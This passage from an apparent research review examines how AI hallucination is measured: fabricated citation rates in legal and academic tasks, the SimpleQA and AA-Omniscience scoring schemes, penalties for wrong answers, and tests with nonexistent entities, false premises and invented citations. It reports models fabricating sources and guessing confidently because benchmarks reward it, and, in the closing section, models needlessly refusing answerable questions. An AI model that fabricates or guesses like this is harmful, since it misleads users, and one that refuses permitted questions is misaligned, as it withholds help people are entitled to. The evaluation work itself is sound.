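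Tools that remove bad citations should also be judged by how many working citations remain, which the error rate doesn't show. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests links and let them correct their answers before submitting them. The share of GPT-5.1's links that were confirmed dead fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent. With the program, GPT-5.1 gave 11.1 links per question, of which 8.7 definitely worked. In the main experiment, which didn't use the program, it gave 46.4 links per question, of which about 42 worked. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the program may not explain the whole drop in the number of links.

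A fair report gives the number of valid references alongside the fabrication rate, because a model that cites one famous textbook in every answer could have a rate of zero. For a fixed set of prompts, the number of valid references per prompt is enough.

### Rates per citation, per answer and per document

A rate per citation tells a reader how far to trust one reference picked at random. Someone about to submit a document usually wants to know whether anything in it is false, and that depends on how many citations it contains. If each citation has probability p of being fabricated, independently of the others, the chance that a document with n citations contains at least one fabrication is

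1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57 percent for court cases, a filing with 10 citations has about a 49 percent chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation, and a filing with 20 has about a 74 percent chance. At the best GPT-4o release's rate of 1.23 percent, the chances are about 12 and 22 percent. These estimates assume that every citation is equally likely to be fabricated, independently of the others. Fabrications probably cluster in documents on obscure subjects, so fewer documents would be affected at the same average rate.

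Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found that newer models cite more cases per document, and that GPT-4o chose less famous cases than GPT-3.5, which mostly cited landmarks. Lawyers and clerks therefore have more citations to check, and each check may take longer.

In the 2023 figures, the fabricated share of citations fell from 55 percent with GPT-3.5 to 18 percent with GPT-4. The average number of fabricated citations per review fell proportionally less, from 2.9 to 1.8, because GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works. The average number of real citations per review rose from 2.4 to 8.1.

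The difference is larger still in long reports. Google's deep research agent gave 113 links per question, about 15 of them hallucinated. OpenAI's gave 41, of which between one and two were hallucinated. GPT-4.1-mini hallucinated 7.4 percent of its links, twice the rate of OpenAI's agent, but it gave only three links per question, so a user would see a hallucinated link in roughly one of every five answers.

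*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 195 of the 2,736 references the model gave, or 7.1 percent, were fabricated. The questions were based on clinical guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons, and only 8 percent of them received an answer in which every citation was fully correct. That share is so low partly because one faulty reference is enough to fail an answer, and partly because wrong details such as a year or page number also count as errors. Fewer than half of the individual references were correct in every detail.

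Studies of legal AI tools often report the share of answers that contain a false citation. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) cites an earlier finding that leading tools gave false citations in 17 to 33 percent of responses. This range can't be compared with GPT-5.1's 6.57 percent, which is a rate per citation, without knowing how many citations the tools' answers contained. At 6.57 percent per citation, about 29 percent of answers with five citations would include at least one false one.

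### Comparing studies and years

Several models appear in more than one study, which makes it possible to see how much the test itself affects the rate.

| Model | Study | What the model had to cite | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Walters and Wilder | Scholarly works on general subjects | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | Liu, Stammbach and Henderson | American court cases | About 25% |
| GPT-5 | Xu and colleagues | A fixed number of computer-science papers | 51% |
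| GPT-5, in ChatGPT | *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | Medical literature | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Xu and colleagues | A fixed number of computer-science papers | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Naser | At least eight papers in four fields | 29% (strict) or 14% (loose) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Xu and colleagues | A fixed number of computer-science papers | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Naser | At least eight papers in four fields | 34% (strict) or 12% (loose) |

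GPT-5's fabrication rate is seven times as high in one study as in the other. The DeepSeek model appears far more reliable than Llama 4 Maverick in Xu and colleagues' results, but the Llama model does slightly better at Naser's looser threshold. Rates for different models therefore can't be compared across studies to decide which model is better.

Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons across studies, because every model gets the same prompts and the same checker. The sample still has to be large enough, and the ranking has to hold under reasonable changes to the matching rule. In Naser's study, GPT-5-mini ranks first at both matching thresholds, but GPT-5-nano drops from second to fifth at the looser one, and Kimi K2.5 drops from sixth to tenth. The checker's database can matter as much as the threshold. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* argues that database coverage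 determines the hallucination rates reported for legal citations. It tried two levels of coverage, and its sample of questions could not establish which models were better under either one.

Fabrication rates in model output are also a poor guide to rates in published papers, whose authors write most references themselves and can remove bad ones. Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin (2026), in *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations*, had nine models generate 74,196 references and also examined 127,063 references from papers published in 2023. They identified eight fabricated references in the published papers, or about 1 in 16,000.

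Studies that give the same prompts to older and newer models are the most useful for judging progress over time. Walters and Wilder found a large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found an even larger one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. After that, whether models improved depends on the company and the product. OpenAI's small model improved from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, partly because it cited less. Anthropic's small model got worse from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, by 8 percentage points at the stricter threshold and 4 at the looser one.

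The rise from 1.23 percent to 6.57 percent between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). In a blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report this result under the heading "New AI models still hallucinate, and often more than before." The heading is accurate compared with mid-2024, but GPT-5.1 hallucinated about a quarter as often as the GPT-3.5 models. All eight models tested were free defaults, which many people without a lawyer are likely to use, and the trend may not hold for the stronger models that companies sell.

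Results for the newest models are still scarce. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from Thai court decisions and compared the statute sections they cited with those the court had relied on. Without a search tool, only five of the models with publicly released weights could recall any Thai law. A legal search tool raised the scores of 27 models and lowered those of the other six, and the best model reached 7.78 out of 10 on a marking scheme from the Thai bar examination. These scores are for the whole legal answer, so they don't show how often a model invents a statute.

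The evidence suggests that models fabricated citations much less often in 2024 than in 2023, with no steady trend since then in the models that researchers have tested repeatedly. It is still uncertain whether the best current models do much better, because none of these studies tested the models of 2023 and the flagship models of late 2026 on the same prompts.

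## Wrong answers, abstentions and the hallucination rate

A model can lower its fabricated-citation rate by citing less and its number of wrong answers by answering fewer questions. Short-answer recall tests measure both what a model knows and how readily it abstains. Each question asks for one fact, such as a name or a date, and the model has to answer without web search or other tools. SimpleQA established this format in 2024, and AA-Omniscience changed the scoring in 2025.

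### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, for example, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They also kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. The scores therefore describe performance on hard questions rather than typical ones.

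A second person answered every question independently, and the team dropped those on which the two people disagreed. A third person then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions. From this person's disagreements with the earlier answers, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3 percent of the questions were faulty. Some were ambiguous, and others had two right answers. One asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, and it was shown there in both 2014 and 2015.

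A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. For example, an answer that names the right footballer is still incorrect if it adds that another player may have scored too.

To get a single number, Wei and colleagues combined the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The result is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two shares. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions not attempted,

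F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

The table gives some of their results in percent. The last column subtracts the incorrect answers from the correct ones, as AA-Omniscience later did.

| Model (2024) | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
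| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku have almost the same F-score, although GPT-4o-mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its expected F-score by guessing whenever it is at least 50 percent sure, but the threshold is usually lower. Compared with abstaining, a guess adds 2 to the F-score's numerator if it is right, and 1 to the denominator whether it is right or wrong. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F-score, which is about 19 percent for GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative that avoids this problem by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a fixed penalty for an incorrect answer.

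SimpleQA is now mainly of historical interest. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong reference answers, redundant questions and an uneven spread of topics in it, and cut it to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. The best model they tested on the new set, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F-score of 55.6. In the same month, Kalai and colleagues wrote that some models got nearly 100 percent on SimpleQA. Those models probably had web search, whereas *SimpleQA Verified* tests memory alone. A SimpleQA score means little unless readers know whether the model could search.

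### How AA-Omniscience asks and grades

The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. In examples from Jackson and colleagues, the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" had many right answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The program discarded a question about the exact date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because answering it requires remembering one web page rather than knowing Python.

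Using a program makes it easy to add topics and replace old questions. But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may give OpenAI's models an advantage.

The prompt requests only the answer and states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better.

A second model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its instructions are more lenient toward tentative guesses than SimpleQA's. One example asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the reference answer is Carl Ginet. If a model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader should mark the reply as not attempted. SimpleQA's grader would probably mark it incorrect. A model that often adds tentative guesses when it admits it doesn't know could therefore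 have a higher error rate on SimpleQA for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

Jackson and colleagues calculate three measures from the four verdicts. With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, so it does not measure how much the model knows. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and the last one wrongly has a hallucination rate of 100 percent, while a model that abstains on every question has a rate of zero.

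The 2025 paper's net score, the Omniscience Index, applies the scoring that Wei and colleagues suggested, with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer. It runs from −100 to 100 and is positive only if the model gave more right answers than wrong ones. Very different models can have the same net score. On 100 questions, a model that gets 50 right and 50 wrong scores 0, and so does a model that abstains on all of them.

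### Results at launch

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. The table shows two of these three and two models that scored below zero. The shares of wrong answers and all the net scores except Claude 4.1 Opus's are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net score |
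|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | Just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | About −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | About −10 |

Claude 4.1 Opus led because it gave fewer wrong answers. GPT-5 answered 3 percent more of the questions correctly but also answered about 18 percent more of them wrongly.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, yet it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Excluding abstentions and partial answers, about 58 percent of its answers were wrong, compared with about 56 percent of GPT-5's. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it gave far fewer definite answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model that abstains often may work well with search tools, since it can look up the answers it lacks.

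Larger models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues note in their launch announcement that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. The leader varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 came first in business; and Grok 4 came first in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

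A model that always abstained would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation but add that no model came close to always abstaining. The most cautious model attempted 42 percent of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65 percent. The hypothetical ranking makes some sense, because someone who believes every answer may be better off with no answers than with mostly wrong ones. But a model that never answers is useless, so a net score near zero should be reported with an accuracy figure.

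Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point instead of a full point for a wrong answer. On the launch figures, that would give Claude 4.1 Opus about 20, GPT-5 about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5, all above the score of a model that always abstains. GPT-5 would also move ahead of Haiku, so the size of the penalty can change how models rank.

### Version 1.1

In October 2026 a new version replaced the original question set. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published with the first version. It added new questions and corrected existing ones that were ambiguous or contained errors. It also changed the grader from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and most models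 score lower on the new one because the questions are harder.

Removing easy questions affects the three measures differently. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and abstains on 20. If the testers remove 20 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls from 60 to 50 percent and its net score from 40 to 25. Its hallucination rate stays at 50 percent because the calculation excludes correct answers. The new questions and the new grader could still have changed the published hallucination rates.

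At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first by net score with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent.

Fable's net score is 22 points below its accuracy, so it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Another 10 percent were abstentions or partial answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore 22/32, or about 69 percent. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between about 65 and 73 percent.

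For Gemini 4 Carbon, the published figures are the net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. If c and i now stand for the shares of right and wrong answers,

c − i = 0.54 and i = 0.11 × (1 − c)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1.11c = 0.65, so Carbon answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and about 5 percent incorrectly.

| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
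|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Partly right or abstained | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | 24% | 7% |

Carbon's 8-point lead over Fable is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, but the 2-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable could be. With 3,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a net score like Fable's a margin of error of about 3 points, though the margin is usually somewhat smaller when comparing two models on the same questions.

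### What a hallucination rate of 69 percent means

Fable failed to give a correct answer to 32 of every 100 questions. In 22 of those 32 cases, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial one, which makes its hallucination rate 69 percent. Only about a quarter of its definite answers were wrong. Both figures apply only to difficult questions that the model had to answer from memory.

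The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57 percent and a hallucination rate of 86 percent. The 86 percent applies to the other 43 questions in every 100, so the model gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, or 0.65 for every right one. The website Live in the Future divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the model gave 1.51 confident wrong answers for every right one. That calculation treats both figures as shares of all questions, which is impossible because they add up to more than 100 percent.

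A wrong answer can be a reasonable risk, so the hallucination rate is not the share of cases in which a model should have abstained, although Artificial Analysis describes it in roughly this way. If a perfectly calibrated model is 75 percent confident in its answer to each of 100 questions and answers them all, it will get about 75 right and 25 wrong. Its net score will be about 50, compared with 0 if it abstains on every question. Answering is therefore the better choice under that scoring, even though it gives the model a hallucination rate of 100 percent.

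Two models' hallucination rates are also calculated on different sets of questions, because each rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. As a model learns more, these questions become fewer and probably harder. A rise in the rate may then mean that the model has learned the answers to questions on which it used to abstain. If a model with 40 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 abstentions learns the answers to 30 of the questions on which it abstained, its hallucination rate rises from 33 to 67 percent, although it still gives only 20 wrong answers.

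A low hallucination rate can also hide a lack of knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in November 2026, at 4 percent, but it was not among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Someone choosing a model will find the numbers of right and wrong answers per 100 questions easier to interpret than the hallucination rate, and can calculate them from any two of the three published measures.

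### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. The model can learn grammar and spelling from recurring patterns, but it can't infer a person's birthday that way. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will give wrong dates for at least a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

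Kalai and colleagues' proof links producing true statements to recognising them. A model that assigns a probability to every statement can also serve as a classifier, by accepting likely statements as valid and rejecting the rest. The model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice the rate at which this classifier misjudges statements in a test with equal numbers of valid and false ones. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the classifier must often misjudge them, so the model must often produce false ones. The result applies to models fresh from pretraining, which developers can later train to abstain.

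The second stage concerns why that later training has not solved the problem. Suppose a model has probability q of answering a question correctly. If the test counts only correct answers, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. This holds even for a birthday picked at random, where q is 1/365. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that abstains when unsure. Developers who select models by accuracy will therefore tend to choose the one that guesses.

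Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit but may still score "I don't know" below an answer that contains hallucinations. They conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will not change the incentive while most of the main benchmarks reward guessing.

In the SimpleQA comparison described earlier, Kalai and colleagues report on OpenAI's website that GPT-5-mini answered 22 percent of the questions correctly and 26 percent wrongly, while o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly. By accuracy, o4-mini is 2 points ahead, but by net score (correct minus wrong) it is 47 points behind, at −51 compared with −4.

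Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested whether scoring models by accuracy would discourage developers from adopting a simple remedy for hallucinations. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. With this remedy, all four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

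### Choosing a penalty

A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess at random. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability q of being right can expect

q − (1 − q)L

points from answering. This is more than zero, the score for abstaining, if q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the testers set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

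L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50 percent requires a penalty of 1 point, 75 percent a penalty of 3, and 90 percent a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 2 for 75 percent, but its own formula gives 3.) Awarding t points for an abstention, or 0.75 points at a threshold of 75 percent, and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be correct. The table shows the November 2026 results recalculated with other penalties.

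| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | Above 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 (net score) | Above 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | Above 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −130 | 18 |

Fable is ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. At a penalty of 3, it scores little better than a model that always abstains.

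The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable, because the prompt mentioned none of these penalties. A model told that a wrong answer would lose 9 points might abstain far more often. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which the prompt states how the test scores wrong answers and abstentions. They say the net score's 50 percent threshold is better than rewarding every guess, but "not uniformly appropriate". They would add the scoring rule to the AA-Omniscience prompt and do the same for mainstream benchmarks, including programming tests. Testers could then vary the penalty and see whether the model abstains more as it rises.

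### Objections

The argument is weakest in linking test scores to the behaviour of finished models. The mathematics shows that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but not how strongly developers respond to that reward. Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations." In the launch results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26 percent and GPT-5 one of 81 percent, even though their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks. Developers evidently have considerable freedom to train for caution, and scoring is probably one of several influences on how often models guess.

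Another objection is that no single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues agree, noting that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Stating the penalty in the prompt makes the test fair to the model, but people rarely state one in everyday questions. A model could follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess too readily when the prompt doesn't mention them. AA-Omniscience's general request to abstain when unsure is probably closer to ordinary use, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

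Penalties also work only if a model can judge how likely it is to be right. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, the models consistently overstated it. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model that is 90 percent sure but right only 60 percent of the time will answer, although it would score better by abstaining. But how often a model repeated an answer was a usable sign of its uncertainty. When the team asked each question 100 times, the answers a model gave most often were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, which did best on this test, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its chance of being correct. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may judge their confidence better.

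Plain accuracy is a reasonable measure when users can check answers quickly and reliably, because a wrong guess then does little harm. A programmer, for example, can run suggested code and discard it if it fails. Jackson and colleagues want penalties for made-up facts, but they accept that attempts at new code may be useful even if they don't work.

Scoring every wrong answer alike is also crude, because a date that is off by a day counts the same as one that is off by a century. Kalai and colleagues call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", because it doesn't capture degrees of error or uncertainty. They defend the division as an improvement on counting only right and wrong.

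A model's accuracy on short questions doesn't reliably predict its accuracy in longer answers. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions both alone and as parts of longer requests, using 600 queries. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it directly, but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on a question's position in the longer request, and right and wrong answers each tended to come in runs.

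## Resistance to prompts that invite invention

Some tests measure hallucination resistance, which is how reliably a model declines or corrects the user when it lacks the knowledge or when the prompt invites it to make something up. They use prompts that have no right answer as worded, such as a request to describe a shop that does not exist. AA-Omniscience also discourages guessing, by penalising wrong answers, but each of its questions has a right answer.

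Knowledge helps a model resist a mistaken question, but a model can know a lot and still go along with one, or know little and admit it. Bang and colleagues gave 13 models from 2024 both the short Wikipedia questions described earlier and prompts about things that do not exist. GPT-4o answered the most Wikipedia questions correctly, 53 percent, but treated 42 percent of the nonexistent things as real. Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest model at the time, answered 32 percent correctly but treated 7 percent of the nonexistent things as real. Across all 13 models, the correlation between these two percentages, calculated from the published figures, is −0.06. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its resistance.

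### Things that do not exist

One of Bang and colleagues' prompts reads, "I'm looking for information on a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse." There is no such shop, so any description of it is made up. The grader needs no reference answer and only has to decide whether the reply treats the shop as real.

Bang and colleagues produced 8,000 prompts by mixing parts of real names for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They produced another 1,950 by having language models invent businesses, events and products, then searching the web to check that the names were not in use. All 13 models accepted the mixed names as real more often than the others. GPT-4o, for example, accepted 66 percent of the mixed names and 19 percent of the others. (The paper's discussion states the reverse, but its results table shows this pattern.) This is probably because a false species name looks like thousands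 of real ones that a model has rarely seen.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a larger test of more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". Jung and Gonen kept only those with no exact match in a collection of web pages, books and academic papers containing more than two trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They ran all the prompts on six small, widely used models. The hallucination rate, defined as the share of replies in which the model did not abstain, ranged from 7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

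The wording of the question made a large difference. On average, the six models hallucinated 16 percent of the time when asked whether a thing existed and 33 percent when asked what it meant. The gap was much wider for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its low reasoning setting. It hallucinated on 4 percent of invented terms when asked whether they existed and on 55 percent when asked what they meant. The model could evidently identify many of the terms as invented, but often failed to do so when the question implied that they existed.

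Larger models were not always more resistant. Llama 3 70B hallucinated 51 percent of the time when asked what invented terms meant, compared with 26 percent for the 8B version.

Some of the "hallucinations" may be reasonable answers. For example, one invented term is "levamisole dermatitis", but levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin. A model that explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has made up very little, yet the scoring rule counts its reply as a hallucination. This problem mainly affects questions about meaning, and may explain part of the gap between them and questions about existence.

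The rule can also be too lenient. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false information in 11 of them, usually because the model went on to discuss related subjects. They also noticed that chatbots with web search often abstain correctly because the search finds nothing, so their results apply mainly to models answering without web search.

### False premises

A question can also contain a false assumption about a real person or event, as in "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity?" Einstein did win the prize, but the committee singled out his work on the photoelectric effect. The best reply corrects the mistake, which is more useful than a refusal. A reply that explains why the committee honoured relativity repeats the mistake and adds a made-up reason.

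A wrong reply may mean that the model lacks the correct information, or that it has the information but accepts the false premise anyway. A tester can distinguish these cases by asking separately what Einstein won the prize for. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts false premises in questions about images into three main types and thirteen subtypes, according to the abilities needed to notice them.

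Anthropic tests whether its models reject false premises and publishes results in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model rejected false premises 80.0 percent of the time, compared with 76.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. These results can't be compared with those in earlier cards because Anthropic had made the test harder.

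Progress since then is also difficult to follow. Anthropic's May card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a false-premise test, but the July card for Claude Opus 5 and the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 list no separate section for one. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in these cards itself, and a developer that chooses its own tests can also drop them.

### Fabricated citations in the prompt

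A prompt may cite an invented source for a claim, which can lead a model to treat the claim as established. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested this effect with a benchmark called AuthorityBench. A prompt in the style of the benchmark might read: "According to Keller et al., Journal of Plant Science, 2011, the answer to 'Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?' is carbon dioxide." The claim is true but the citation is made up, so a good reply would confirm the claim without vouching for the source.

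The benchmark has 110,282 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Khurana and colleagues compared five conditions: claims with no citation, true claims with a real or a fabricated citation, and false claims with a real or a fabricated citation. They tested seven models, three on the full set and four on a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts. They gave another language model, Qwen3-8B, the correct verdict on each claim and used it to check whether the reply contained a hallucination.

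Like Bang and colleagues' rate for short questions, the hallucination rate here excludes refusals from the denominator. Excluding them made little difference because every model refused less than 2 percent of the time.

Adding a citation, real or fabricated, raised the hallucination rate of all seven models when results were averaged over true and false claims. The table shows the effect of fabricated citations.

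| Model | Hallucination rate, true claim with fabricated citation | Increase over true claims without a citation | Effect of a fabricated citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 points | Fewer hallucinations |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 points | Fewer hallucinations |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 points | Fewer hallucinations |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 points | More hallucinations |
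| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 points | More hallucinations |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 points | More hallucinations |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 points | No clear change |

For two of the seven models, Khurana and colleagues' figures contradict their statement that a true claim with a fabricated citation was the worst condition for every model. Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 42 percent of false claims with no citation, and DeepSeek V3.2 on 19 percent, both higher than their rates in the table.

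Real citations also raised the rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini. Each citation gave an author, a venue and a year but no title, so it was rarely possible to tell from the citation whether the work existed. The journal's prestige made almost no difference. The citation's position mattered more, and citations at the start of the sentence ("According to...") were among the most harmful in most models.

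Khurana and colleagues suggest that the effect of a citation depends on the model family, which would explain the lower rates on false claims. In Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, a citation seems to trigger a closer check of the claim's credibility, which exposes more false claims. In the Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, it seems to act as an endorsement, which makes false claims more convincing. The two Gemma models differ in size but reacted in the same direction, which is some evidence that the reaction depends on the family.

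The three models that hallucinated less on false claims also had the three largest increases in hallucination on true ones. A simple explanation is that the citation made these models more likely to reject any claim, true or false. Closer scrutiny should instead have reduced hallucination on both. The increases on true claims also fit badly with the paper's description of the problem as deference to authority, since a model that deferred to a citation would accept the true claim attached to it.

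The effect was largest in general knowledge, where Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 hallucinated on more than 77 percent of true claims paired with fabricated citations. In law it was small and often not statistically significant. Khurana and colleagues attribute this to the distinctive language of legal texts and to low starting rates, but a low starting rate leaves more room for an increase. In six models, hallucination rates were lowest when the citation gave only a surname and a year, and were sometimes lower than for claims without a citation.

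### Needless refusals

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on prompts about nonexistent things. Bang and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models did this for medicines, declining to give information whether or not the medicine existed. A resistance test therefore also needs matching questions that the model should answer.

The table combines results from Bang and colleagues' two tests for five of the models they evaluated. The difference is the share of impossible requests a model declined minus the share of answerable questions it declined, calculated before rounding.

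| Model (2024) | Declined: nonexistent things | Declined: answerable questions | Difference | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 93% | 57% | 36 | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 83% | 4 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 16% | 54 | 18% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60% | 64% | −3 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 4% | 54 | 53% |

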